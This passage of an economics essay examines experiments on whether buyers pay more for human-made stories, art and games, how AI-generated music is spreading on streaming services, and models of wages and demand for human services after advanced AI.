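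What people said clearly did not match what they did, but the experiment was too small to show that the label has no effect on payment. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations in rating would be expected to lower offers by about 1.3 cents, which is less than the margin of error of around two cents either way. The result rules out a premium for human writing above about 15%, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. These readers were also halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever had written it.

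### Auctions of pictures

Experiments with pictures have produced conflicting results. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auctions with real stakes in which Mandel and Imas found that people offered less for art they believed involved AI. Even slight AI involvement lowered the value a great deal, as if the AI had contaminated the picture. These auctions are the best evidence that people pay more for human-made work when real money is at stake. McGurk and Khachaturov use them to argue that buyers will pay for verified human work, though they acknowledge that industrialization did not generally make skilled artisans' work more valuable.

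Imas and Mandel also found that exclusivity, meaning that other people can't have the same picture, raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by only 21%, according to a summary of Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?*. Concertgoers may also be paying partly for exclusivity, since a show happens once and has a limited number of seats.

Other researchers found no premium. An earlier laboratory study by Lane, Pickard and Walker concluded that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production.

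### Computer games designed by people and by an AI

The largest of the experiments with real payment is *Creative destruction* (October 2026), by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. It used 1,025 people and more than 1,600 computer games to test two reasons people might keep creative jobs. Humans might know better than an AI what other humans will enjoy, or buyers might prefer human work for its own sake.

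In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They began with a plain black-and-white game, similar to Tetris or Pong, and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions for rewriting it. They could play the current version between rounds. Afterwards they acted as customers for other people's games, stating the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the improved game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. The study used Abel and Johnson's price rule, and the designer received the amount the customer stated.

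The language model was at a disadvantage because it received only one request, to make the plain game more creative, engaging and fun, and could not play the result or improve it. Its one-paragraph reply went to the same coding agent. Customers were still willing to pay an average of $0.47 for its games, compared with $0.37 for the games people had designed.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 180 professionals, including graphic designers, content creators and people who worked in video games. A separate group of 549 customers then valued the professionals' games, some of the amateurs' and the AI's. The professionals' games got higher quality ratings than the amateurs' but still sold for less than the AI's. Customers found the AI's games more fun, creative and polished.

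When the researchers ranked the games in each group by price, the AI's were higher-priced at every level except the very bottom, so even the best human-made games didn't beat the AI's best. This may be partly because the AI put more ideas into its instructions. Its single message averaged 235 words, while a professional's three messages totaled 89 words and an amateur's totaled 60.

The designers wrongly expected their own games to sell for more than the AI's. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs predicted a difference of 9 cents and professionals predicted 17 cents. Most of their surprise came when they read the idea, before there was any game to play, and on average they then changed their predictions in the AI's favor.

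To test whether buyers value human design for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some customers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. If buyers do, the AI's lead should shrink among customers who were told. Customers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference is well within what chance would produce.

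The customers had noticed the labels, since they correctly remembered who had designed a game 93% of the time. Without labels they could not tell the games apart, and put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's games. Telling some customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, concern for writers' livelihoods was one of the most common reasons people gave for valuing human writing, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes sympathy will support human work.

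But these results don't rule out a small premium. The margin of error on the 0.8 cents is about six cents either way, so knowing that a person had designed a game could have added as much as seven cents to buyers' offers, nearly a fifth of what they offered for human games. In the first study alone, the labels cut the AI's lead from 11.8 cents to 7.5. A premium for human-made games would have that effect, but the change could also be due to chance. Even a premium of seven cents would only have brought the human games level with the AI's.

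### How much of this applies to musicians

The human designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also used AI. The label told customers that a game was the work of "another participant who worked with an AI", so they were comparing games made by a person using AI with games made by AI alone. If Mandel and Imas are right that a little AI involvement causes most of the loss in value, customers may have valued both kinds of game less, and the gap between them would be small even if people would pay a good deal for work made without AI. The experiment did not include any such work, which is the closer comparison to a human pianist in a hotel bar.

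The games were also new and anonymous, and most people played each one for about a minute, while music fans often follow an artist for years. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear how far their results extend to superstar markets such as music and books, and that familiarity between makers and buyers might bring out a preference that a label doesn't. Thornley's fans are a small piece of evidence for this, since they moved much more than other listeners even when he wasn't there.

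A famous name can also help sell things its owner did not make. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that people said in survey answers that they would pay more for products carrying an AI-generated image when the prompt included an artist's name, though it did not measure actual purchases. Together with ABBA Voyage, this suggests that some of the money people spend out of loyalty to an artist could go to machine-made work.

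Most working musicians aren't famous. Wedding guests have usually never heard of the band, and people in a hotel bar may not know the pianist's name. Like the game designers, these musicians are anonymous to their audience, but they are in the room, where they can take requests and talk to the guests. None of the payment experiments let buyers meet the person who made the product, so the label experiments are better evidence about musicians who make recordings than about those who play live. They are most relevant to background music, which people rarely choose because of who made it.

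The pictures, stories and games were also bought in private. Abel and Johnson point out that people might pay extra for human work to show others what they value. A couple who hire a string quartet for their wedding are paying partly for what their guests will see, but nobody else sees people buy the ending to a short story on their own computer.

### Experiments that would settle the question

*Valuing AI Art* (2026) has one of the best designs so far for measuring the human-origin premium. In June 2026, researchers at Newcastle University and Hamburg University of Technology registered a plan to auction art prints and mugs printed with short poems. Before the auctions, other people guess whether a human or an AI made each item, and the researchers keep only the items whose origin people can't detect. They then pair human and AI items that people say they would pay about the same for. This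 comes close to holding quality equal, which is the hardest part of measuring the premium.

In the auctions, each buyer has £12 and learns either that all the items are human-made or that all are AI-made. Buyers bid in groups of four, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. With about 250 buyers for each version, the experiment should usually detect a difference of around 58p in the average bid.

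A similar experiment with songs could use three labels, for music made without AI, by a person using AI, and by AI alone. That would show whether Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment missed a premium for human work because its human designers used AI. Some songs should come from artists the buyers already follow and some from strangers, and buyers should be able to keep listening for months. The experiment would also have to be large. Shrinking the margin of error in the games experiment from six cents to two would take about nine times as many customers, or roughly 7,600.

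Researchers would need a different experiment to measure the presence premium, and they could come close by repeating the Thornley study and selling the seats. Volunteers would state the most they would pay for each of two events in the same hall, one with the band on stage and one with a life-size film of the band playing. A random draw would decide which event was for sale and at what price. The crowd, the songs and the star's name would be the same at both, so the difference between a person's two offers would be close to what they would pay for the band's presence. Repeating the experiment with an unknown band would show how much of that amount depends on fame.

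Even this wouldn't show what a restaurant or bar would gain by hiring a pianist, because diners don't buy a ticket for the music. To measure that, owners would have to vary the music themselves. For example, twenty restaurants could each flip a coin every evening for three months, hire a pianist on heads, play recordings on tails, and compare the takings. The average difference would be the venue's premium from the model of the invented town, and each owner could compare it with the pianist's fee. If the restaurants kept the result secret until the diners arrived, the difference would reflect only how much longer people stayed and how much more they ordered. If they announced it in the morning, the difference would also include spending by customers who came for the pianist, some of whom would otherwise have gone to a neighboring restaurant.

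## Machine-generated music on streaming services

Streaming services already come close to the song experiment described above, because they offer human and machine-made music side by side for the same monthly fee. What people play can show whether they choose human music when it costs the same, as long as they know which is which, but not how much they would pay for it.

Song generators such as Suno and Udio are a closer parallel to advanced AI than the phonograph was. They turn a line of text into a finished song, including vocals. Record companies needed musicians for each new recording, but these generators don't, so a recording ban like the one the musicians' union called in 1942 wouldn't slow them down.

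### Uploads and plays

The French streaming service Deezer scans new uploads for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound. In November 2025, it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, or 34% of new uploads (Deezer, 2025). By January the number was 60,000 (Deezer, 2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that by June it was about 90,000, and that AI songs made up more than half of uploads on the busiest days.

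Apple Music and Tidal have also given similar figures. AppleInsider reported Apple's figures from an interview with Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) gives Tidal's.

| Service | AI share of new uploads | AI share of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, June 2026 | More than 50% on peak days | 1% to 3%, mostly fraudulent |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | More than a third | Under 0.5% |
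| Tidal, late August to November 2026 | 43%, and over 60% on November 6 | Not given, but 96% of AI songs had no plays at all |

Even the small share of plays overstates how much people listen to AI songs. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of these songs in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% rate still holds, genuine listening to AI songs is roughly 0.15% to 0.5% of all plays on Deezer, about the same as Apple's figure.

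Fraud pays because of how most services divide their money. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of all plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to share out over 250 million plays, or 0.4 cents a play. Someone who uploads 1,000 generated songs and has bots play each one 1,000 times collects about $4,000. That money comes out of everyone else's share, and no single song has enough plays to look suspicious. Without a generator, the same scheme would take 1,000 recordings. Deezer withholds payment for the fake plays it catches. On its figures, AI songs receive at most about a third of those plays, so most go to songs that people made or to AI songs that the software missed.

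Fraud explains many of the uploads, but there are other reasons why AI songs get so few plays. The upload figures count only new songs, while the listening figures cover the whole catalogue. Spotify's catalogue has about 250 million tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood*. Someone who plays the same Beatles album every week lowers the AI share of listening without having rejected AI music. Many new songs by unknown human artists must also go unheard, but Tidal gave no figure for those to compare with its 96%.

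Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why so few people hear them. Its 1% to 3% figure therefore partly reflects this policy. A fair test would compare AI songs with new songs by unknown human musicians that the service recommended equally often, and none of the three services has published that comparison.

### What listeners can hear and what they say they want

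In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer. It played them three tracks and asked whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed. All three tracks were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were AI-generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

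The 97% failure rate is less dramatic than it sounds, because listeners presumably had to get all three tracks right, and someone who got two right still failed. Suppose people could hear no difference and called any track human 80% of the time because they are used to human music. Their chance of correctly labeling two AI tracks and one human track would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, almost exactly the share who passed. If they had tossed a coin for each track, 12.5% would have passed. The result is consistent with listeners being unable to tell the difference, but three clips of one kind of music are weak evidence about music in general.

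People's stated preferences were clearer. Eighty percent agreed that services should label fully AI-generated music. Among streaming users, 45% wanted to filter it out and 40% said they would skip it without listening, though 66% said they would try it once out of curiosity. When Ipsos repeated the survey a year later, Deezer (2026) again reported 80% in favor of labels, while 41% wanted a filter and 61% said they would try an AI song once.

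In the second survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services that October, and found that 57% of them had at least one AI song. Ipsos had surveyed different people, and people who switch services may have unusual tastes. But if the two groups were alike, at least 31% of streaming users would be wrong about their own playlists. One AI song among several hundred puts someone in the 57%, so the figure is compatible with AI's tiny share of plays.

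Deezer licenses its software for detecting machine-generated music to other companies, so it gains from publicity about listeners who can't tell that music from human-made music and want it labeled. That is a reason to be careful with Deezer's headlines, though Ipsos did the polling.

### AI acts with audiences

Some AI acts have found large audiences. In 2025 listeners took up the Velvet Sundown, a band whose creators released generated photographs of its imaginary members, according to Fortune (2026). That November "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, with generated vocals, instruments and artwork, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart, the German broadcaster DW reported. The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a small number of paying fans can put a song at the top. In Sweden in 2026 an AI-generated song drew more than five million Spotify plays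 within weeks and topped the Swedish Top 50, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026), a brief news digest.

These cases are evidence against the idea that listeners will avoid machine-made songs because the songs are bad. They are much weaker evidence about the human-origin premium, since many of the listeners probably didn't know that a machine had made the music. To find out whether people who say they dislike AI music mean it, we would need to know how many kept playing the Velvet Sundown after its use of AI became public. Spotify says its listeners object to artist profiles that look human and turn out not to be. Those listeners may be objecting to being fooled, and might not object to an act that was open about its origins.

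Fans seem to accept some uses of AI by human artists but not others. In the 2026 survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favorite artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one.

### Whether a listener can act on a preference

On most services, listeners who want human music have to rely on uploaders to say whether a song was made with AI. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI, and Apple's tags also depend on disclosure, although Schusser says Apple can detect AI music itself. An uploader who profits from passing off a generated song as a band's work has little reason to declare it. Spotify is adding an "AI Persona" badge for invented artists, but the badge doesn't show how a song was made.

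Detection also misses some AI music. In December 2026 the press obtained a major record company's report on AI tracks that had millions of plays but were not labeled as AI (Houghton, 2026, *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*). The acts included Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, and Deezer was one of the five services that had not labeled them (Lee, 2026, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*). Deezer estimates that it misses about two in every 1,000 AI songs, or about 180 of the 90,000 uploaded each day. If the missed songs include some of the most popular ones, AI's real share of listening is higher than Deezer's figures show.

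Some services have gone beyond labeling AI songs and banned them. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, did so in January 2026. Tidal announced in November that it would reject wholly AI-generated songs from December 9 and delete the 29 million it already had, while still accepting songs made with some help from AI. If many listeners moved to services with bans, that would be some of the first evidence from an ordinary market that people will go to trouble for human music, though some might choose Tidal for other reasons.

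Deezer may soon offer a more direct comparison. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company promised to add a switch before the end of the year that removes AI songs and artists from a user's search results. The share of users who turn it on could be compared with the 41% to 45% who told Ipsos they wanted a filter. Because the switch is free to use, even a high share would show a preference but not a willingness to pay. A low share would be harder to interpret, because people often leave settings alone and Deezer already keeps AI songs out of its recommendations.

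### Session players, commissions and the 2028 forecast

Plays on streaming services leave out the work where musicians may have the most to lose, such as music for advertisements. A company that needs thirty seconds of music for an advertisement can hire a composer and players, buy a track from a production music library, or generate one. The audience didn't choose the music and seldom knows who made it. In the venue model, the premium for a human is probably close to zero, unless the company fears complaints, while the cost gap is the whole fee. Session players are in a similar position. Fans may insist that their favorite singer is a person, but the survey answers on production suggest that they are less concerned about how the rest of the recording is made.

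This is still mostly reasoning, because there doesn't seem to be a public count of recording sessions or advertising commissions that tracks this work the way the union's 2% levy tracked the work of cinema musicians. Upload figures can't be used to count lost sessions, because hardly any of the people uploading ninety thousand generated songs a day would have hired a band.

The best-known estimate is a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk from AI by 2028. It comes from a 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it in its announcements.

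Streaming is not on course for a loss of that size. If genuine plays of AI songs are about 0.5% of the total, and each one replaced a play of a human song, human creators would lose about 0.5% of the pool. Genuine plays of AI songs would need to grow about fiftyfold in two years to take a quarter of it. Uploads have grown quickly since the forecast, and AI songs' share of plays on Deezer rose from about 0.5% in late 2025 to between 1% and 3% in 2026, but most of those plays were fake. The forecast could still prove right if the losses come from advertising, film and library music, or if services stop holding AI songs back. It is also hard to disprove, because revenue "at risk" may never be lost.

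If listening does grow, who gets paid will depend on licensing deals. Universal, the largest record company, settled with Udio in October 2025 on terms that keep Udio's songs on Udio's platform, according to Music In Africa's *Spotify explores AI music interaction amid licensing challenges*. Songs that stay there can't draw on the royalty pool that human artists share. But Universal has also licensed a Spotify tool for making AI remixes and covers of existing songs, and Spotify's co-chief executive Alex Norström has talked of one song becoming 10,000 versions. Licenses like these pay whoever owns the song and the recording, and a guitarist who played on the original for a session fee usually owns neither. A band that might once have recorded a cover gets nothing from an AI cover, though nobody would have hired a band for most of the 10,000 versions.

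## Whether the musicians' case supports forecasts about work after advanced AI

Musicians who lose studio work to song generators may still find work on stage. Several economists extend that hope to the whole workforce, arguing that machines will make most things and people will earn a living from whatever customers still want a person to do. Ozimek relies on the example of musicians more directly than the others do.

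### Ozimek's argument

His essay for EIG has five steps:

1. Machines have been able to play music for over a century.
2. People still earn money by playing it, in hotel bars as well as concert halls.
3. Customers must therefore want what Ozimek calls "the human touch" enough to pay for it.
4. People buy more of the human touch as they get richer, and AI could make the country much richer.
5. Demand for human work will therefore last, and the government can build on it by redistributing income and subsidizing wages.

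He extends the second step beyond music to waiters, cashiers, travel agents and salespeople, whose work he thinks machines could largely have taken over by now.

Ozimek concedes that a machine can be so much cheaper or better that customers give up the human touch, and he gives the cinema musicians as an example. He also concedes that AI may leave many workers worth less to an employer than the lowest wage they would accept, especially if they keep moving into trades that machines then take over. In the accompanying podcast, Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), he calls the link between income and the human touch a conjecture and says the human touch is hard to quantify.

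Other economists had already considered jobs of this kind. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, analyzed a future in which machines drive down wages until labor becomes economically redundant. Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in the slides *Non-Existent Future of Work*, listed seven objections to that prediction, including that customers prefer human providers. They called the jobs this preference would save "nostalgic".

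*What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why some paid work might last even if AI did every task better. Machines may be more useful elsewhere, customers may prefer a process without machines, and some decisions may seem to require a person's moral judgment. The history of musicians is evidence only about the second reason, customers' preferences.

### How far musicians can stand in for other workers

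Musicians and singers hold about 170,400 of the 170.3 million jobs in the United States, or about one in a thousand. If demand for live music grew tenfold and each musician played as many hours as now, their jobs would equal about 1% of today's total. An occupation this small could survive under almost any outcome for other workers.

Ozimek also picked his examples from occupations that survived. Telephone operators gave callers a human voice, but dial telephones replaced most of them. A fairer test would list every job that a machine could fully do in, say, 1925 and count how many people still do each one.

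Most of Ozimek's examples outside music also fail the first step, because machines have taken over only part of the work. He writes that tablets on restaurant tables have, in theory, automated the waiter's job. The tablets take orders and payments, but somebody still has to carry the plates. Self-checkout similarly leaves the scanning to the customer. Musicians are a much better test, because a recording does the whole job of filling a room with music.

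Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks performers are the wrong comparison. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that customers value partly because a person is involved. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which together provide nearly 50 million American jobs, about 29% of the total.

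In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor. Machines might do the paperwork and the diagnosis, but the job survives if patients will pay more to hear the news from a person.

The 50 million figure counts jobs in these fields today, when no machine can do everything a nurse does, so it doesn't measure how many patients would pay extra for a nurse if a machine were just as good. Imas agrees that this information doesn't exist. To get it, researchers would have to ask customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task.

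Starbucks may be the best evidence from an ordinary business. According to Imas, the company automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each store. It also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so any gains may not be due to the baristas alone.

Musicians also differ from most workers in how much of their customers' time they use. A typical show in a British grassroots venue has about 14 listeners per performer. The United States has roughly two people for every job. If every American spent ten hours a week at shows like these, all year, they would provide about 74 hours of stage work per worker. Even with three hours of rehearsal for every hour on stage, that comes to about 300 hours of work a year. To give every worker 2,000 hours on stage, each American would have to attend for about 14,000 hours a year, which is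 more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

Live events could employ more people if they were smaller, for example if a singer performed at a dinner for eight. A private tutor or masseur already provides an hour of work for each hour of a customer's time. Handmade furniture takes up hardly any of the buyer's time, so it could employ many more people than concerts if buyers care who made it.

### Do richer customers buy more human work?

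A "normal good", in Ozimek's words, is one that people buy more of when their income rises. This isn't enough to support the forecast, because musicians would still lose hours if spending on live music rose more slowly than their pay. Human services would have to be closer to a luxury, with spending that rises at least as fast as income.

Imas offers evidence that spending shifts toward services as people get richer. A study he cites, by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, attributes over 75% of the historical shift in spending among farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

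The economist Philip Trammell accepts that richer people spend more on human work at any given time, but doubts that the pattern will last as technology improves. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) sets out his argument with a small model, which first shows how well things could go for workers. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human service. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

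10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Each extra unit of machine-made goods or human service adds less satisfaction than the one before. Goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and service only 1, so these customers care far more about goods. Prices depend on what one more unit is worth, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for service, where K and L are the quantities of each. The number of workers is fixed, so L stays at 1. Human service takes 12% of all spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10, because goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

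Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. The formula can allow for that if its first part becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as new goods appear. If N keeps pace with K, an additional unit of goods keeps its value. Human service then falls from 9% of spending when K is 10 to 1% when K is 100.

He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. Horses, cheese and yurts would get easier to produce while a song would always take a singer the same time, so the economist might have predicted that people would end up spending nearly all their money on songs. Instead, they bought cars and phones. A concert also takes up an evening, and as other ways of spending an evening improve, people may turn down even a free concert.

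Imas replies that he and Trammell are asking different questions. Trammell asks whether workers will keep a large share of income in the very long run. Imas accepts that this share may fall and argues only that spending and jobs will move toward human services. He also thinks that industrialization hurt craftsmen because most customers were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that spending will move back toward human work once basic goods are cheap enough.

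Music is a good place to look for that second stage, since recordings became cheap long ago and incomes have risen greatly. By Baumol's figures, the share of income Americans spent on live performance shrank as radio and sound film spread, then held steady after the Second World War. An income elasticity of about 1 would produce a steady share. The figures stop in 1982, before the recent growth in concert revenue, much of which went to a few stars.

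### Presence, human origin and proof

For most of the past century, live musicians competed with recordings of other people. A café owner who replaced a trio with a jukebox was still buying human playing, so the choice doesn't show whether customers care if a person made the music. Even if customers pay extra to have a performer present, it doesn't follow that they would pay extra for work made by a person. If they pay extra only for presence, AI could take over the work of session players, illustrators and translators, even if wedding bands keep their jobs.

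Imas and Mandel's auctions of art prints suggest that buyers will pay more for some goods because a person made them. But Imas told Patel that offers for a human-made print fell a lot when buyers heard there would be 500 copies. Mass-produced human work may therefore earn little extra. In *Creative destruction*, buyers paid no more for computer games when they learned that a person had designed them.

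#### Could a machine supply the presence?

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) predicts demand for more human-like AI, including physical robot bodies, in settings where a human-like presence helps, such as caregiving and companionship.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that a machine can make up for the missing human touch by being much better at the rest of the job. He imagines a therapist program that is available at any hour, never gets tired and knows its patient perfectly. Some patients might choose it over a person.

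Chess is the best counterexample. Computers easily beat the best players, but people spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers, and accusing a player of getting help from a machine causes a scandal. Even Trammell finds it hard to imagine people paying less to watch humans play football than to watch robots. But spectators at a match want to see what a person can do, and diners listening to a hotel pianist may not. Also, very few chess and football players are paid well.

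#### Can buyers tell?

People at a bar can see that the band is human, at least until robots become hard to tell from people. Someone buying a recording or online tutoring has to take someone's word that a person did the work. One partial remedy is Content Credentials, tamper-evident records attached to a file that show how it was made and edited. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that such a record doesn't establish whether a person's judgment was an essential part of the work. Software for detecting AI text remains unreliable.

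McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally, and later on certifiers. Certification would favor large sellers. Suppose it costs $200 to check that people wrote and played a song, and buyers will pay 40 cents more for a certified one. The seller recovers the cost of the check only after 500 sales, which many unknown musicians would never reach. McGurk and Khachaturov also warn that the platforms that run the checks could keep the premium.

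McGurk and Khachaturov argue that demand for human work may grow as machine-made work becomes common, because proof of a human maker will become scarcer and more of a status symbol. This could happen, but surveys of music listeners don't show it yet. The share of streaming users who wanted to filter out AI music fell slightly between Ipsos's two surveys for Deezer, while uploads of AI songs were rising sharply. McGurk and Khachaturov also doubt how many workers the market could support. They think it may pay well per unit but provide few livelihoods, with the people who profit from AI as its main customers.

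### Pay when many trades shrink at once

Some of Washington's dismissed cinema musicians found other occupations within a year, and young women who might have become telephone operators became typists and waitresses. In both cases, other employers still needed people. If machines took over most trades within a few years, pianists, typists and accountants might all be applying for the same jobs.

Competition like that could restore many of the hours musicians had lost, but at lower pay. In the invented town, only 100 restaurants kept a trio at $20 an hour once they could buy the machine, but 600 would hire one at $10. Ozimek concedes this problem when he says some workers may be worth less than the lowest wage they would accept.

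Baumol's cost disease protects workers less than it seems to. Imas hopes it will help them by making human services more expensive relative to machine-made goods and increasing their share of spending. But in Baumol's model, musicians' pay rises because car factories compete for the same workers. Fully automated factories wouldn't compete for workers, so musicians' pay would rise only if customers wanted more music.

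Restrepo's model suggests why it might not rise for long. He divides work into *bottlenecks*, such as energy and food, which have to expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Live performance and hospitality are his examples of supplementary work that people may keep doing. But once machines can do a job in principle, the worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If a program and a robot could satisfy a hotel's guests for $25 an hour, the pianist couldn't earn more than $25, however rich the guests became. Human work would continue, but its share of national income would shrink toward zero.

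A reply to his paper, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), shows how much depends on one assumption. Suppose output is

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β,

where C is thinking work, P is physical work, A is the level of technology and β is a number between 0 and 1. If the economy can't do without some physical task that only people can perform, workers keep the share β of all income for good, however much computing power there is. The same would be true of the human touch if customers refused every substitute at any price and couldn't do without it. Restrepo thinks neither is true of live music, and the packed cinemas of 1930 support that view for at least one kind of it.

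Workers don't have to become poorer when their share of income is small or shrinking. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and keep producing what they produced before. He acknowledges that the proof fails if workers in the zone have to compete with machines for land, energy or other scarce resources, though he expects AI to make those more plentiful too. The proof also concerns total wages, so workers in a particular trade could still earn less.

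Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to live on. They think most people would still be much better off because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. The piece appeared on the blog of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. After discussing Restrepo's paper, one of the two hosts of the podcast empiricrafting raised from 70% to 71% his estimate of the chance that real wages will be higher a century after advanced AI arrives.

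Who gets the remaining jobs may also change. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* argues that people will get relational jobs through relationships, a return to a much older idea of work. Some musicians found work in a similar way in 1913, through union halls.

### A scenario with numbers

How much human work could customers' preferences support across a whole economy? Suppose that today each worker produces $100,000 a year and earns $60,000 of it. Wages of about 60% of income are close to the historical norm that Patel gives. A worker puts in 2,000 hours, so pay is $30 an hour. Then assume the following:

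- AI triples income to $300,000 per worker, and machines do all work except the services for which customers want a person.
- Customers spend 20% of their income on those services today. Nobody has measured this share. It is lower than the 29% of jobs in Imas's relational fields, because some of those customers would presumably accept a machine.
- Workers receive 60% of that spending, and the rest pays for rooms, equipment and profit.
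- Customers spend the same total on these services whatever the price, so lower pay buys proportionally more hours.
- A dollar always buys the same amount of machine-made goods, and customers' spending depends on average income, which means that the gains from AI are widely shared.

If income triples, spending on human services rises by a factor of 3^ε, where ε is the income elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, spending per worker rises from $20,000 to $60,000, of which workers receive $36,000. The table shows the results for different elasticities.

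| Income elasticity | Human services' share of spending | Total pay per worker | Hourly pay if everyone works 2,000 hours | Hours per worker at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | $20,800 | $10.40 | 690 |
| 1 | 20% | $36,000 | $18.00 | 1,200 |
| 1.5 | 35% | $62,400 | $31.20 | 2,080 |
| 2 | 60% | $108,000 | $54.00 | 3,600, so pay would rise instead |

An elasticity of 1.5 would keep everyone working full time at slightly more than today's pay. Spending on live performance since the war suggests an elasticity of roughly 1. At that level, everyone could work full time for $18 an hour, or 60% of workers could keep full-time jobs at $30. Workers' share of all income would fall from 60% to 12%.

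The result depends even more on the starting share, which is the share of income customers spend today on services for which they would insist on a person. If that share is 5%, every dollar figure in the table falls by three quarters, and full-time pay at an elasticity of 1 is $4.50 an hour. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, slightly less than mining, according to Forethought. If people wanted only that work from other people, full-time pay would be about $1 an hour.

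Faster growth is the best reply to these gloomy figures. Human services can employ everyone full time at today's pay if

starting share × (growth in income)^ε ≥ 1.

With a starting share of 20%, incomes would have to grow fivefold if the elasticity is 1, and 25-fold if it is 0.5. If AI does make people that much richer, even a modest taste for human work could support everybody, which favors Ozimek's argument. But with a starting share of 1.1% and an elasticity of 1, incomes would have to grow about 90-fold.

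Whether the elasticity or the starting share matters more depends on how much incomes grow. If incomes triple, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 triples workers' pay, while raising the starting share from 1.1% to 20% multiplies it by 18. If incomes grow 100-fold, the same change in elasticity multiplies pay by 100, so the elasticity matters more. The survival of live music is weak evidence about either number, since bar bands would still find work in most versions of this scenario.

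The higher rows also assume that Restrepo and Trammell are wrong. If customers would accept a machine that cost $25 an hour, nobody could earn $31.20 or $54. If new machine-made goods kept appearing, as Trammell expects, the elasticity would be lower over time than a comparison of rich and poor households suggests.

If the gains were widely shared, as assumed, workers would be harder to find. With an elasticity of 1, the owners of machines and buildings receive $264,000 for every worker. If everyone shared that equally, few people would wait tables full time for $18 an hour, so pay would rise and hours would fall. Musicians might be an exception, since many already play for very little. If the owners kept the money, workers would need the jobs, but demand would come from a small group of customers who can each attend only one concert at a time.

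Ozimek's answer to low pay is a wage subsidy. In the podcast that Economic Innovation Group published with his essay, he suggests that rapid growth could pay for a subsidy that guarantees workers $40 an hour. If buyers paid $18 an hour, the subsidy would cost $22 an hour, or $44,000 a year for each full-time worker, which is about 15% of income in the scenario. If buyers paid only $4.50, it would cost $71,000 a year, or 24%. A country three times as rich might be able to afford either, but in the second case the government would pay nearly nine tenths of the wage.

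Whether the government should do that depends on what work is worth to the people doing it. Ozimek believes work matters for well-being beyond the pay. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* analyzes how a planner who wanted to maximize total welfare would divide work and income as machines improved. The planner would phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. If a pianist who loves playing and an usher who hates ushering produced equally little, the planner would phase out the usher's job first.
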